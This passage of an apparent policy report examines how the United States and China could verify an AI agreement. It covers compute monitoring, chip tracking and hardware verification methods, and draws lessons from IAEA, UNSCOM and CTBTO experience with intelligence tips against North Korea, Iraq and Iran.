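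Both superpowers had an interest in keeping other countries dependent on them for images, which gave them a reason to look for practical difficulties. Some of the difficulties were still real. The American points about voting and raw images apply to any AI agency that depends on intelligence from Washington and Beijing. The point about cost is weaker now. Hashimoto (1994), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, proposed reviving the agency with the help of civilian satellites, and the IAEA now buys commercial images when it wants to check a site. Much of the old gap in imagery has closed without an international agency, but a gap remains in intercepted messages and human sources, which may matter more for finding a secret AI project.

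### The nuclear-test monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes closest to giving countries with weak intelligence the same evidence as countries with strong intelligence. Its organisation, the CTBTO, has built most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect shock waves in the ground and oceans, sound too low for people to hear, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. They send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, which sends the raw data and its own analysis to every signatory. The treaty is not in force, but the network is running, and the United States and China are both signatories.

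The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations record explosions whether or not anyone suspects the country responsible. They detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, and even a government with no seismologists could see the results. The data centre helps to locate and characterise an event but does not declare violations; the member states decide what the event was. Once the treaty is in force, a member could request an inspection based on the network's data, its own national technical means, or both. The United States would still know more than most members because it has a separate detection system, but the others would have enough evidence to challenge it or request an inspection.

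The network avoids two of the American objections to the satellite agency. It serves a single treaty whose terms negotiators had already settled, and its members can see the evidence without first voting on whether somebody cheated. The CTBTO can also detect a nuclear test without a station on the culprit's territory, because the explosion shakes the ground in other countries. An AI agreement would lack this advantage, since a training run sends no comparable signal across a border.

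A host country has more control over evidence that is harder to detect from abroad. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site killed several nuclear specialists, and within days some of the Russian stations that monitor the air for radioactivity stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. Stations in other countries could still work, but an AI network would depend on sensors inside the two powers' own data centres, which either country could switch off. The other side would at least know that the data had stopped, and it could respond if the agreement treated missing data as a reason for an inspection.

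### What two unequal powers would need

The side with weaker intelligence can rely more on measures that give it evidence before it has any grounds for suspicion, such as routine inspections, flight quotas, compulsory data exchanges and sensors that report continuously. These measures work less well when the monitored country can choose which data to share, as in New START's telemetry exchange, or can cut the data off. A right to demand inspection of a suspicious site helps the weaker side less if it must first produce evidence, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

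Two governments can create most of these measures without a multilateral body. The 1991 START treaty combined data exchanges, telemetry and a dozen types of inspection without any international staff. American negotiators also tried to make the rights look equal. The United States had no mobile long-range missiles, but it classified its Peacekeeper missile as mobile so that Soviet inspectors could monitor an American plant while Americans monitored a Soviet one. China has enough engineers to analyse inspection reports and chip records itself, without an international agency.

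A multilateral body is more useful if the weaker side wants evidence from other countries. It could place sensors in data centres that American or Chinese companies rent abroad, where some host governments would accept international equipment more readily than a great power's. Its neutral staff could also lend some support to the weaker side's accusations. Both benefits require the body to collect its own evidence routinely, because if it waits for tips, the stronger intelligence service will largely decide where it looks.

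The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would do this for declared chips, but it relies partly on intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones, which would again put the side with weaker intelligence at a disadvantage. Routine inspections do not reach undeclared sites, so the 0.6 in the example would fall to zero if A moved its cheating to one. B could ask for a quota of inspections that it did not have to justify, but with 15 visits a year and 1,000 plausible buildings, it would have only a 1.5% chance each year of picking the right one.

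## Whether direct monitoring of AI computing can replace intelligence

The side with weaker intelligence would have less to fear if instruments inside every data centre gave both governments the same readings. In the example of the two powers, B would learn as much from a sensor in A's data centre as A would from one in B's. The choice between a bilateral commission and an international inspectorate might also matter less, since either body would see the same readings. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in 2026 by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such instruments, suggests that both countries could slow their AI development "without having to naively trust one another".

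Harack and colleagues give the technical reason for hoping that direct monitoring can replace intelligence. Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and attach instruments to them, which they cannot easily do with data or algorithms. This argument works well for declared chips but much less well for hidden ones. Even at declared sites, somebody has to build the instruments, guard them and interpret the readings.

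### Three ways to check a claim

In November 2026, twelve American, Chinese and European authors offered a common vocabulary for these methods in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers how governments can turn a broad goal into a claim that somebody can check. One of Amodo's examples of such a claim is that a certain group of chips runs only finished models and never trains new ones. Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and describe them as complementary. Other researchers' designs show how each could work.

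Oversight means that people examine the operator's premises and records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator declares 10,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 30 days the chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations. The operator declares that it used nine-tenths of these to answer customers' requests and none for training. Inspectors count the chips, read the electricity meters and interview the engineers, but cannot account for the remaining 10²⁴ operations. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or the operator may have used them to train a model as large as the 2025 draft agreement would allow anyone to train. An error of 10% in the inspectors' estimate would be enough to hide such a training run. The evidence goes first to the inspectors and then to whoever employs them.

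Regulators in the United States, China and the European Union already audit AI developers to some extent, but those audits rely on developers' reports about themselves. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisory board, warns that such reports do not replace outside checks.

Proof-based verification relies on evidence that an outsider can test. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the code and data, and gives the verifier digital fingerprints of these records. A fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The verifier then picks some intervals and repeats the calculations. If the result matches the next saved copy, the operator's account of that interval is probably true.

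The verifier needs the model to repeat the calculations, but neither power would give its model to the other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the researcher Yonadav Shavit's proposal to do the checking on a neutral group of computers that both sides trust. The other government could then see only whether the records passed.

Cryptography might eventually make the shared computers unnecessary. Dong, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Shavit, however, judged such proofs too inefficient for training runs of the size a treaty would cover. A successful check would also not show whether the same chips had done something else between the declared jobs, so the verifier would still need an account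 of all the chips' working time.

Infrastructure-based verification builds the check into the chips or the equipment around them. The operator declares its jobs, and a device called a tap, placed on the network cables, captures the data passing between the chips. Software at the site compares the traffic with the declared jobs, and both governments receive the same short report. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic in this way for later checks.

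Chips can also help confirm where they are. The operator declares an address, and a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Whoever runs the servers sees the result, so China would presumably want to run some of them. The method gives no information about what the chip is computing.

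### How ready the methods are

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed verification under deliberately difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms would quickly get more from the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might regulate even that work. On these assumptions, they judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years.

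Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a similar view in the same month, based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It describes six layers of verification: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work. The chip features, taps and sensors will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. The paper does not propose doing without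 national intelligence, since it includes it as one of the six layers.

Ansari's survey of April 2026, which grades 20 mechanisms by readiness, is less optimistic. It draws on published work and takes the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Of the six methods for verifying an operator's claims, only physical inspection was ready for use, and even there the most demanding kind of audit, meant to detect active deception, was not yet feasible. Repeating parts of a training run and counting operations on the chip itself both still needed research. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. The total of five and a half to eight years is somewhat longer than Harack and colleagues allowed. Devices that engineers can attach to existing chips could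 arrive sooner.

By the summer of 2026 a few of these devices had reached the pilot stage. Amodo was building a system that used network taps and repeated calculations, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was testing verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of specialists controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both failures and successes. Its results should be better evidence than the developers' own confidence, but the pilots involve far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

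### The request of July 2026

Much of the remaining work needs money and official support, and on 28 July 2026 people at the leading American AI companies asked for both. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that the results could exceed human understanding or control. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to slow down now.

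The signatories were individual employees. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list saved that day, has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

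The statement does not mention China or verification, or suggest who should operate the tools. According to a comment in Mowshowitz's post, the United States and China would be enough to begin with. OpenAI hopes to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". U.S. leadership would probably get equipment built fastest, but it would also give Beijing a reason to distrust it.

### What two governments could do alone

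| Method | What both sides need to develop | Who holds the equipment | Who reads the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and interviews | Access rules and a few agreed instruments | The inspectors | The inspectors and their employer |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Software and computers that both trust | Both governments, or a neutral host | Both governments, as a pass or fail |
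| Taps, sensors and chip features | Devices whose design both have examined | The operator, under the other side's seals | Both governments, as a short report |

Two governments could do all of this without an international body. Amodo cites a precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Shih and colleagues discuss how to produce research on AI verification that both sides can trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) includes verification among the subjects that rivals could study together.

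Joint development matters most for features inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 already contains secret keys, set at manufacture, that can be used to verify what software it is running. A Chinese verifier would have to trust an American company's keys, and an American verifier would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. A separate tap or sensor is easier to agree on because engineers from both countries can design it together and keep it simple. Each side could also take apart randomly chosen devices from a finished batch. This would catch altered devices, but not a weakness in the shared design that only one side had noticed.

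American policy may instead lead the two countries to develop verification technology separately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends strong verification for US export controls, partly because this would test methods that a later AI agreement could use. The tests would be useful, but Chinese officials would first encounter the technology as a way to keep chips out of China.

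Keeping the equipment secure is harder than building it, because most of it has to sit in data centres that the monitored side controls. Ansari argues that the equipment does not need to resist every attack as long as attacks leave traces, which is also the standard for the IAEA's seals. The shared computers for repeating training runs could be in a neutral country, or each power could host one set, with staff from both countries at both sites. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar arrangement when they kept inspectors at each other's missile plants in Votkinsk and Magna.

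Once the monitoring equipment works, reading its output is the easiest part of verification to do bilaterally. If both governments receive the same report, they do not need a third party to read it, and the side with weaker intelligence services gets the same information as the other.

Anomalies would be much harder to resolve. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. If such software wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, a data centre that ran 1,000 of them would produce 50 false alarms. Ansari found no published study of the false-alarm rate for power monitoring alone. Engineers could resolve most of the alarms from the operator's records, but a few would probably involve military work or a customer's secrets, and the operator would refuse to explain them.

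A consultative commission could discuss those cases but could not decide them if the two sides disagreed. An international technical staff could at least offer an outside opinion. Direct monitoring therefore makes the choice between bilateral and multilateral verification less important for collecting evidence, but hardly changes its importance for interpreting that evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI hardware, does not consider who would run the controls or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

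### What intelligence would still have to find

A sensor can monitor only the chips it is attached to. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and divide the problem into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They conclude that this last task would fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Even very good instruments at declared sites would leave the two powers in the example as unequal as before at hidden sites.

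Large sites are fairly easy to find unless someone has tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods would find most data centres with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips or more, which draw about 10 megawatts. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. This estimate rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Below 10 megawatts, data centres look increasingly like other commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively trying to conceal a site could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

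How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals would prohibit training runs above a stated size. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. At a hypothetical rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a secret project would need roughly the following numbers of chips.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in 30 days | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
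| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 800 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |

A government would have to hide one of the world's larger data centres, or several smaller ones working together, to break the highest limit within a year. Breaking the lowest limit would take less equipment than fits in a shipping container. A stricter agreement therefore depends more on intelligence, even though its supporters are likely to want more certainty. Better algorithms will also push negotiators towards lower limits.

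Records of who owns AI chips could replace some of the intelligence that governments now rely on. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. These figures are public, so the side with weaker intelligence can use them too, but a million chips is still enough for a very large secret project.

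The gap would stop growing if every new chip went from the factory to a monitored site. Such tracking is plausible today because few companies make the most advanced chips. It would require monitors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments would stop production at any factory they could not track. Ansari warns that more companies may be making the most advanced chips by the time the research on monitoring is finished.

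Restrictions on research would depend even more on intelligence. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Experiments often need far less computing than training a finished model, and researchers can develop ideas on paper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such rules and acknowledges that research on verification could also help people evade them. Most of the evidence would come from people. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection, but only two would track where researchers work.

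Few supporters of direct monitoring propose giving up intelligence gathering. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies collect more intelligence on foreign AI development while the government speeds up work on verification technology. Amodo expects its instruments to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

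## How inspectorates have handled accusations from interested states

Governments would still need intelligence to find hidden AI projects, so an international inspectorate would have to deal with tips. The United States and China would probably supply the best-informed tips about each other. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that effective verification depends on sharing intelligence, even though sharing is risky for both the governments that give it and the organisations that receive it.

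Suppose, with invented numbers, that Indonesia thinks there is a 20% chance that China is cheating on an AI agreement. The United States would accuse China 90% of the time if China were cheating and 45% of the time if it were not, because a false accusation might also be useful to the United States. An American accusation would therefore raise Indonesia's estimate only to 33%. Inspectors then run their own test, which detects 80% of cheating states and wrongly implicates 4% of honest ones. A positive result raises Indonesia's estimate to 91%, and a negative one lowers it to 9%. If the inspectors only repeat the American evidence, the estimate stays at 33%.

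The IAEA and a UN commission have handled several accusations from interested states since 1992. Their contribution depended mostly on what their inspectors could find out independently.

### North Korea, 1992–93

In 1992 the IAEA obtained satellite photographs of two apparent nuclear waste stores at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre. North Korea had left both out of its declaration that May under its new safeguards agreement. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's head, said only that the information came from a third party. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an extract from the agency's official history, identifies the third party as the United States, which had fought North Korea and still kept troops in South Korea.

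The inspectors had their own reasons for doubt. North Korea had shown them less than 100 grams of plutonium and said that it had separated all of it from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Separation leaves waste behind, and plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have matching isotopes. The samples did not match, and the agency's analysis pointed to several operations. The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, but samples from the suspected waste stores might have helped. Waste is also much harder to hide than plutonium. By Blix's figures, separating 5 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a warhead, would leave about 1,000 cubic metres of waste.

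In September 1992 two agency officials visited one of the suspected stores and saw a one-storey building that held military equipment. Photographs taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. The officials also visited another site that month, decided it was unrelated to nuclear work, and dropped it. Photographs from that autumn showed North Korea covering the second suspected store with earth. It had also erased the road and planted trees and shrubs.

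North Korea answered that both sites were military, and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration and that it could not then ignore what it knew about the two sites. Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. When North Korea did not agree, he showed the photographs to the Board of Governors in a closed session. An American participant in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recalls this as the first time the Board had seen third-party information. The Board had previously held that the staff should not use the kind of information that only some states could provide.

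The Board supported Blix without a vote. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accused agency officials of joining a hostile country's plot. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, with China and Libya voting against. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons.

The process took eleven months from the declaration, which is quick for such cases. But the finding of non-compliance was about North Korea's refusal to cooperate. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) notes that North Korea did not give access to either site, so inspectors never confirmed what the photographs appeared to show. The agency's involvement still made the accusation much stronger, because anyone who thought the Americans had doctored the photographs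 would still have had to explain the samples.

### Iraq, 1991–98

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. According to a January 1999 UN report, UNSCOM's methods included asking governments for information, which the Council required them to provide.

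In December 1994 UNSCOM asked several governments what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel, which Iraq had hit with missiles during the Gulf War, supplied documents on a British company's sale of ten tons of growth media, according to JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession*. Growth media are nutrients for growing bacteria and have ordinary medical uses, so the documents alone did not prove that Iraq had made weapons.

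UNSCOM could compare states' accusations with its own evidence. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which the Federation of American Scientists compiled from UN reports, describes how the inspectors tried to account for Iraq's purchases and interviewed more than 50 Iraqi personnel. Iraq acknowledged importing nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so it had bought almost two centuries' supply of a product that the manufacturer guaranteed for four or five years. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospital laboratories normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because an opened pack soon spoils.

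When UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995, Iraqi officials said they had distributed the growth media for medical use. Asked for the media or the paperwork, they said both had been destroyed in the 1991 uprisings, according to Wright (1995). They also said the size of the order was a one-off mistake. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological warfare agents but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted that too in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its military industries, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM then had the main production plant, Al Hakam, destroyed.

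Iraq's August admission was largely due to the defector, but Iraq had made the July admission before he left, seven months after UNSCOM asked governments for help. UNSCOM's work on growth media is probably a better precedent for AI than Yongbyon. Inspectors could compare a foreign supplier's records of chip sales with what the buyer said the chips were for, and the buyer could not destroy the supplier's copy.

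Close work with intelligence services later badly damaged UNSCOM. The Iraqi security units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that in 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, let inspectors carry radio scanners into Iraq. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation, installed automatic equipment and sent the intercepts straight to its National Security Agency. Washington let only Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, and Butler's American deputy see the results, and it kept material that might help it destabilise the Iraqi government. American officials said they had passed on everything relevant to the inspections, but UNSCOM could not check this.

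The US government confirmed that operation and defended it as help that UNSCOM had requested, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. A second allegation was more serious but less well supported. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, summarises a March 1999 *Washington Post* report that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and that the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. The *Post* relied on unnamed American officials, and the White House and State Department declined to comment directly. Butler and Ekeus said they had known nothing about it. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, report that Butler had already insisted that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". If the *Post*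 was right, he may have been telling the truth as he knew it, but that would have done little to reassure Iraq.

By then UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq, and they never went back. A UN panel reviewed their work in March 1999 and concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles, although important gaps remained, especially over biological weapons. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so the verdict was partly a self-assessment. Still, although the spying gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out, it cast little doubt on what they had already found.

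The panel recommended that intelligence should flow only to the inspectors, except in conversations needed to clarify it, and that the UN should employ more of the staff directly. Governments had lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and paid their salaries. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired most of its own. Blix, who led UNMOVIC, promised that intelligence would flow strictly one way, according to the Arms Control Association. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that an inspectorate has to both be independent and look independent.

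In 2002 and 2003, UNMOVIC and the IAEA again had to judge accusations from interested states. The United States and Britain alleged that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, and governments passed leads to the inspectors. A former inspector writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that by early 2003 the nuclear team was highly confident that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort. In March the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, which it had received from the United States about a month earlier, were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The inspectors had been right, and governments that wanted an independent view had one, but the accusers acted on their own judgment. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war, records Blix's view that inspectors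 still needed intelligence in a closed society and had to analyse it critically.

### Iran, 2005–25

Iran's adversaries supplied the IAEA with two large sets of documents. In 2005 the United States showed agency officials files that had apparently come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The files described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile nose section that might hold a nuclear warhead. Other governments added material, and by November 2011 the agency had information from more than ten of them.

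The agency checked the documents against interviews, procurement records and satellite images. In a report that month, it judged the information credible overall. But the agency had little physical evidence, and Iran refused for years to let inspectors visit a building at the Parchin military complex where it had allegedly tested explosives. By the time Iranian staff took samples there in 2015, under the agency's supervision, Iran had extensively altered the site.

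Iran called the documents forgeries, although it accepted that some details were accurate and said that these concerned civilian or conventional military work. It also complained, reasonably, about the procedure. The agency held much of the material only in electronic form, and the governments that had supplied it would not let the agency give Iran copies, which made it hard for Iran to point out any evidence of forgery.

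The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, gave neither side everything it wanted. It found that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and had continued some activities afterwards. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it saw no credible sign of such work after 2009. The Board closed the matter two weeks later, which cleared the way for that year's nuclear deal with Iran, so critics could suspect that diplomacy had influenced the timing.

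In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named another warehouse, at Turquzabad, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the accusation on site in early 2019 and took samples, which contained particles of processed uranium. The agency then asked to visit two more undeclared places. Iran refused from January to August 2020, but inspectors later gained access, and samples from both places also contained uranium.

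Iran dismissed the archive as a fabrication and said the agency should not act on Israeli claims. It later suggested saboteurs might have contaminated the sites. The agency did not accept every part of the case against Iran. In 2023 it stopped pursuing its questions about one site after Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles. In May 2025 it concluded that three undeclared sites, including Turquzabad, had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

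On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. As with North Korea, the formal reason was a failure to cooperate, in Iran's case since 2019. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials said that the agency had helped to justify the attack, adding to older complaints that it serves Western governments. Even if the inspectors did everything correctly, their finding could still be useful to the accuser.

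### Why governments share or withhold intelligence

A government that discovers a violation often has a reason to keep quiet about it, as *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) explains. Telling other governments might lead them to help stop the violation, but showing them the evidence could reveal an informant or a satellite's abilities. The violator could then find the informant or hide from the satellite. An international body can help if it can keep the evidence secret, analyse it and act on it.

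Carnegie and Carson, political scientists at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They used new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and all known cases of nuclear proliferation.

The first result fits the Yongbyon case, since the Board saw the American photographs behind closed doors. The second is harder to attribute to secrecy. The agency's attitude to intelligence changed in the early 1990s, soon after the Cold War ended and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme alarmed governments. Either of these events could have reduced proliferation or increased sharing on its own.

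Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that protected sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence and conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness. Their paper *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicity can weaken rules by showing that violations are common and making them look more threatening to other states. Governments that enforce the rules therefore publicise violations selectively. They might be just as selective with tips, and send an inspectorate few about friendly states.

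The secrecy that would have protected an American or Israeli source also kept Iran from examining the documents used to accuse it. Independent evidence eases this conflict, since inspectors could show Iran the results from Turquzabad without showing it the archive.

### When inspectors made an accusation more credible

The accusations gained the most credibility when inspectors had evidence that did not come from the accuser. They took their own plutonium samples in North Korea and their own swabs at Turquzabad. In Iraq they had the import figures, which Iraq had acknowledged. In the laptop case the agency had much less evidence of its own, so readers' views of the 2011 report depended heavily on whether they trusted the governments that supplied the rest.

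It also mattered that inspectors did not always support the accusers. The agency dismissed a site near Yongbyon, declined to say in 2015 that Iran had gone beyond studies, and exposed the Niger documents as forgeries. If an inspectorate confirmed every tip, its confirmation would be no evidence that a tip was true. In the invented example, a test that came out positive for every suspect, guilty or innocent, would leave Indonesia's probability of guilt at 33%.

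Inspectors of AI facilities would have trouble finding evidence as durable as uranium. Samples taken at one Iranian site in 2020 still contained uranium particles, though the site had apparently been out of use since about 2003. A government that moved its chips out of a building would leave some wiring and cooling equipment behind, but nothing that showed which model it had trained there. The best independent evidence might be purchase records, electricity bills and former employees. Such evidence is closer to that in the growth-media case, and inspectors would probably need the accused state to give an implausible explanation, as Iraq did.

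The Iranian cases also moved far too slowly for AI. The IAEA took ten years to reach a final assessment of the laptop files and seven to reach a finding on the archive.

### If the accused is a great power

None of the three accused states was a great power. Iraq had just lost a war when it accepted inspectors who could go anywhere, and UNMOVIC doubted that such broad inspection powers would be a model for the future. It also attributed whatever success the inspections had to military, political and economic pressure, particularly from the Security Council's permanent members. The United States and China are two of those members, and no coalition could put comparable pressure on either.

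In 1993, the IAEA Board could look at American photographs of Yongbyon in a closed session because North Korea was not in the room. The same approach would work badly against China, which would probably sit on an AI agency's board. If inspectors presented American photographs of a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials would learn what American satellites could see. The board could exclude the accused state from the session, but neither the US nor China is likely to join an agency that might discuss secret evidence against it in its absence.

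Each power could also accuse the other. North Korea had no intelligence service that could document American violations, whereas China could answer a tip about a site in Inner Mongolia with one about a site in Texas. The inspectors might then feel pressure to find against both or neither, whatever the evidence. But counter-accusations could also help, since a government that expects to be accused has a reason to insist on fair rules for handling tips.

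UNSCOM's history gives Beijing a specific reason to be wary, because the United States kept part of the Iraqi intercepts and would be the other party to the agreement. A one-way rule and staff employed by the inspectorate itself would each answer some of the concern. But UNMOVIC found that people with hands-on experience of making chemical and biological weapons came from very few countries. People who have trained the most advanced AI models are mainly in the United States and China, so an inspectorate would struggle to find enough experts without ties to either. The equipment would raise the same worry, since UNSCOM reportedly did not notice antennas inside devices it used every day.

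Even good evidence might not lead to a finding of noncompliance. Eleven of the IAEA Board's 35 members abstained in the vote on Iran, even though Iran could do little economic harm to most of them. More would presumably hesitate to vote against China or the United States, since many of them depend on those countries for trade or protection.

But an innocent great power could gain from inspection. In the example, a test that found nothing would lower Indonesia's estimate from 33% to 9%, below where it stood before the accusation. Iraq gained little from the inspectors' doubts in 2003 because the United States invaded anyway. China would not need to fear an invasion, and could use a clean result to keep other countries from joining American sanctions. It would have to weigh that benefit against what inspectors might learn inside the data centre.

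## Whether neutral states can inspect between adversaries

UNSCOM borrowed nearly all of its staff from governments, some of which had a stake in what it found. The United States and China could instead ask a few countries outside their rivalry to inspect them both. Those countries would lend officers or engineers, which could save the years needed to build an inspectorate with a permanent international staff. In Korea in 1953, a commission of this kind met five days after the armistice, whereas the IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding, as Belfield notes.

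The Korean commission is the clearest test of the idea, and American and Chinese commanders were on opposite sides of that armistice.

### What the Korean armistice set up

The Korean armistice stopped the fighting between the UN Command, which the United States led, and the North Korean and Chinese armies. Each side expected the other to use the pause to rearm, so the agreement tried to keep both forces at their existing strength ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand*, 1953). Under paragraph 13(c), each side could bring in up to 35,000 troops a month, but only to replace troops who had left. Under paragraph 13(d), it could replace a destroyed or worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicle or weapon only with one of the same type and effectiveness. All replacements had to enter through ten named ports, five on each side,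 and each side had to report every shipment of weapons.

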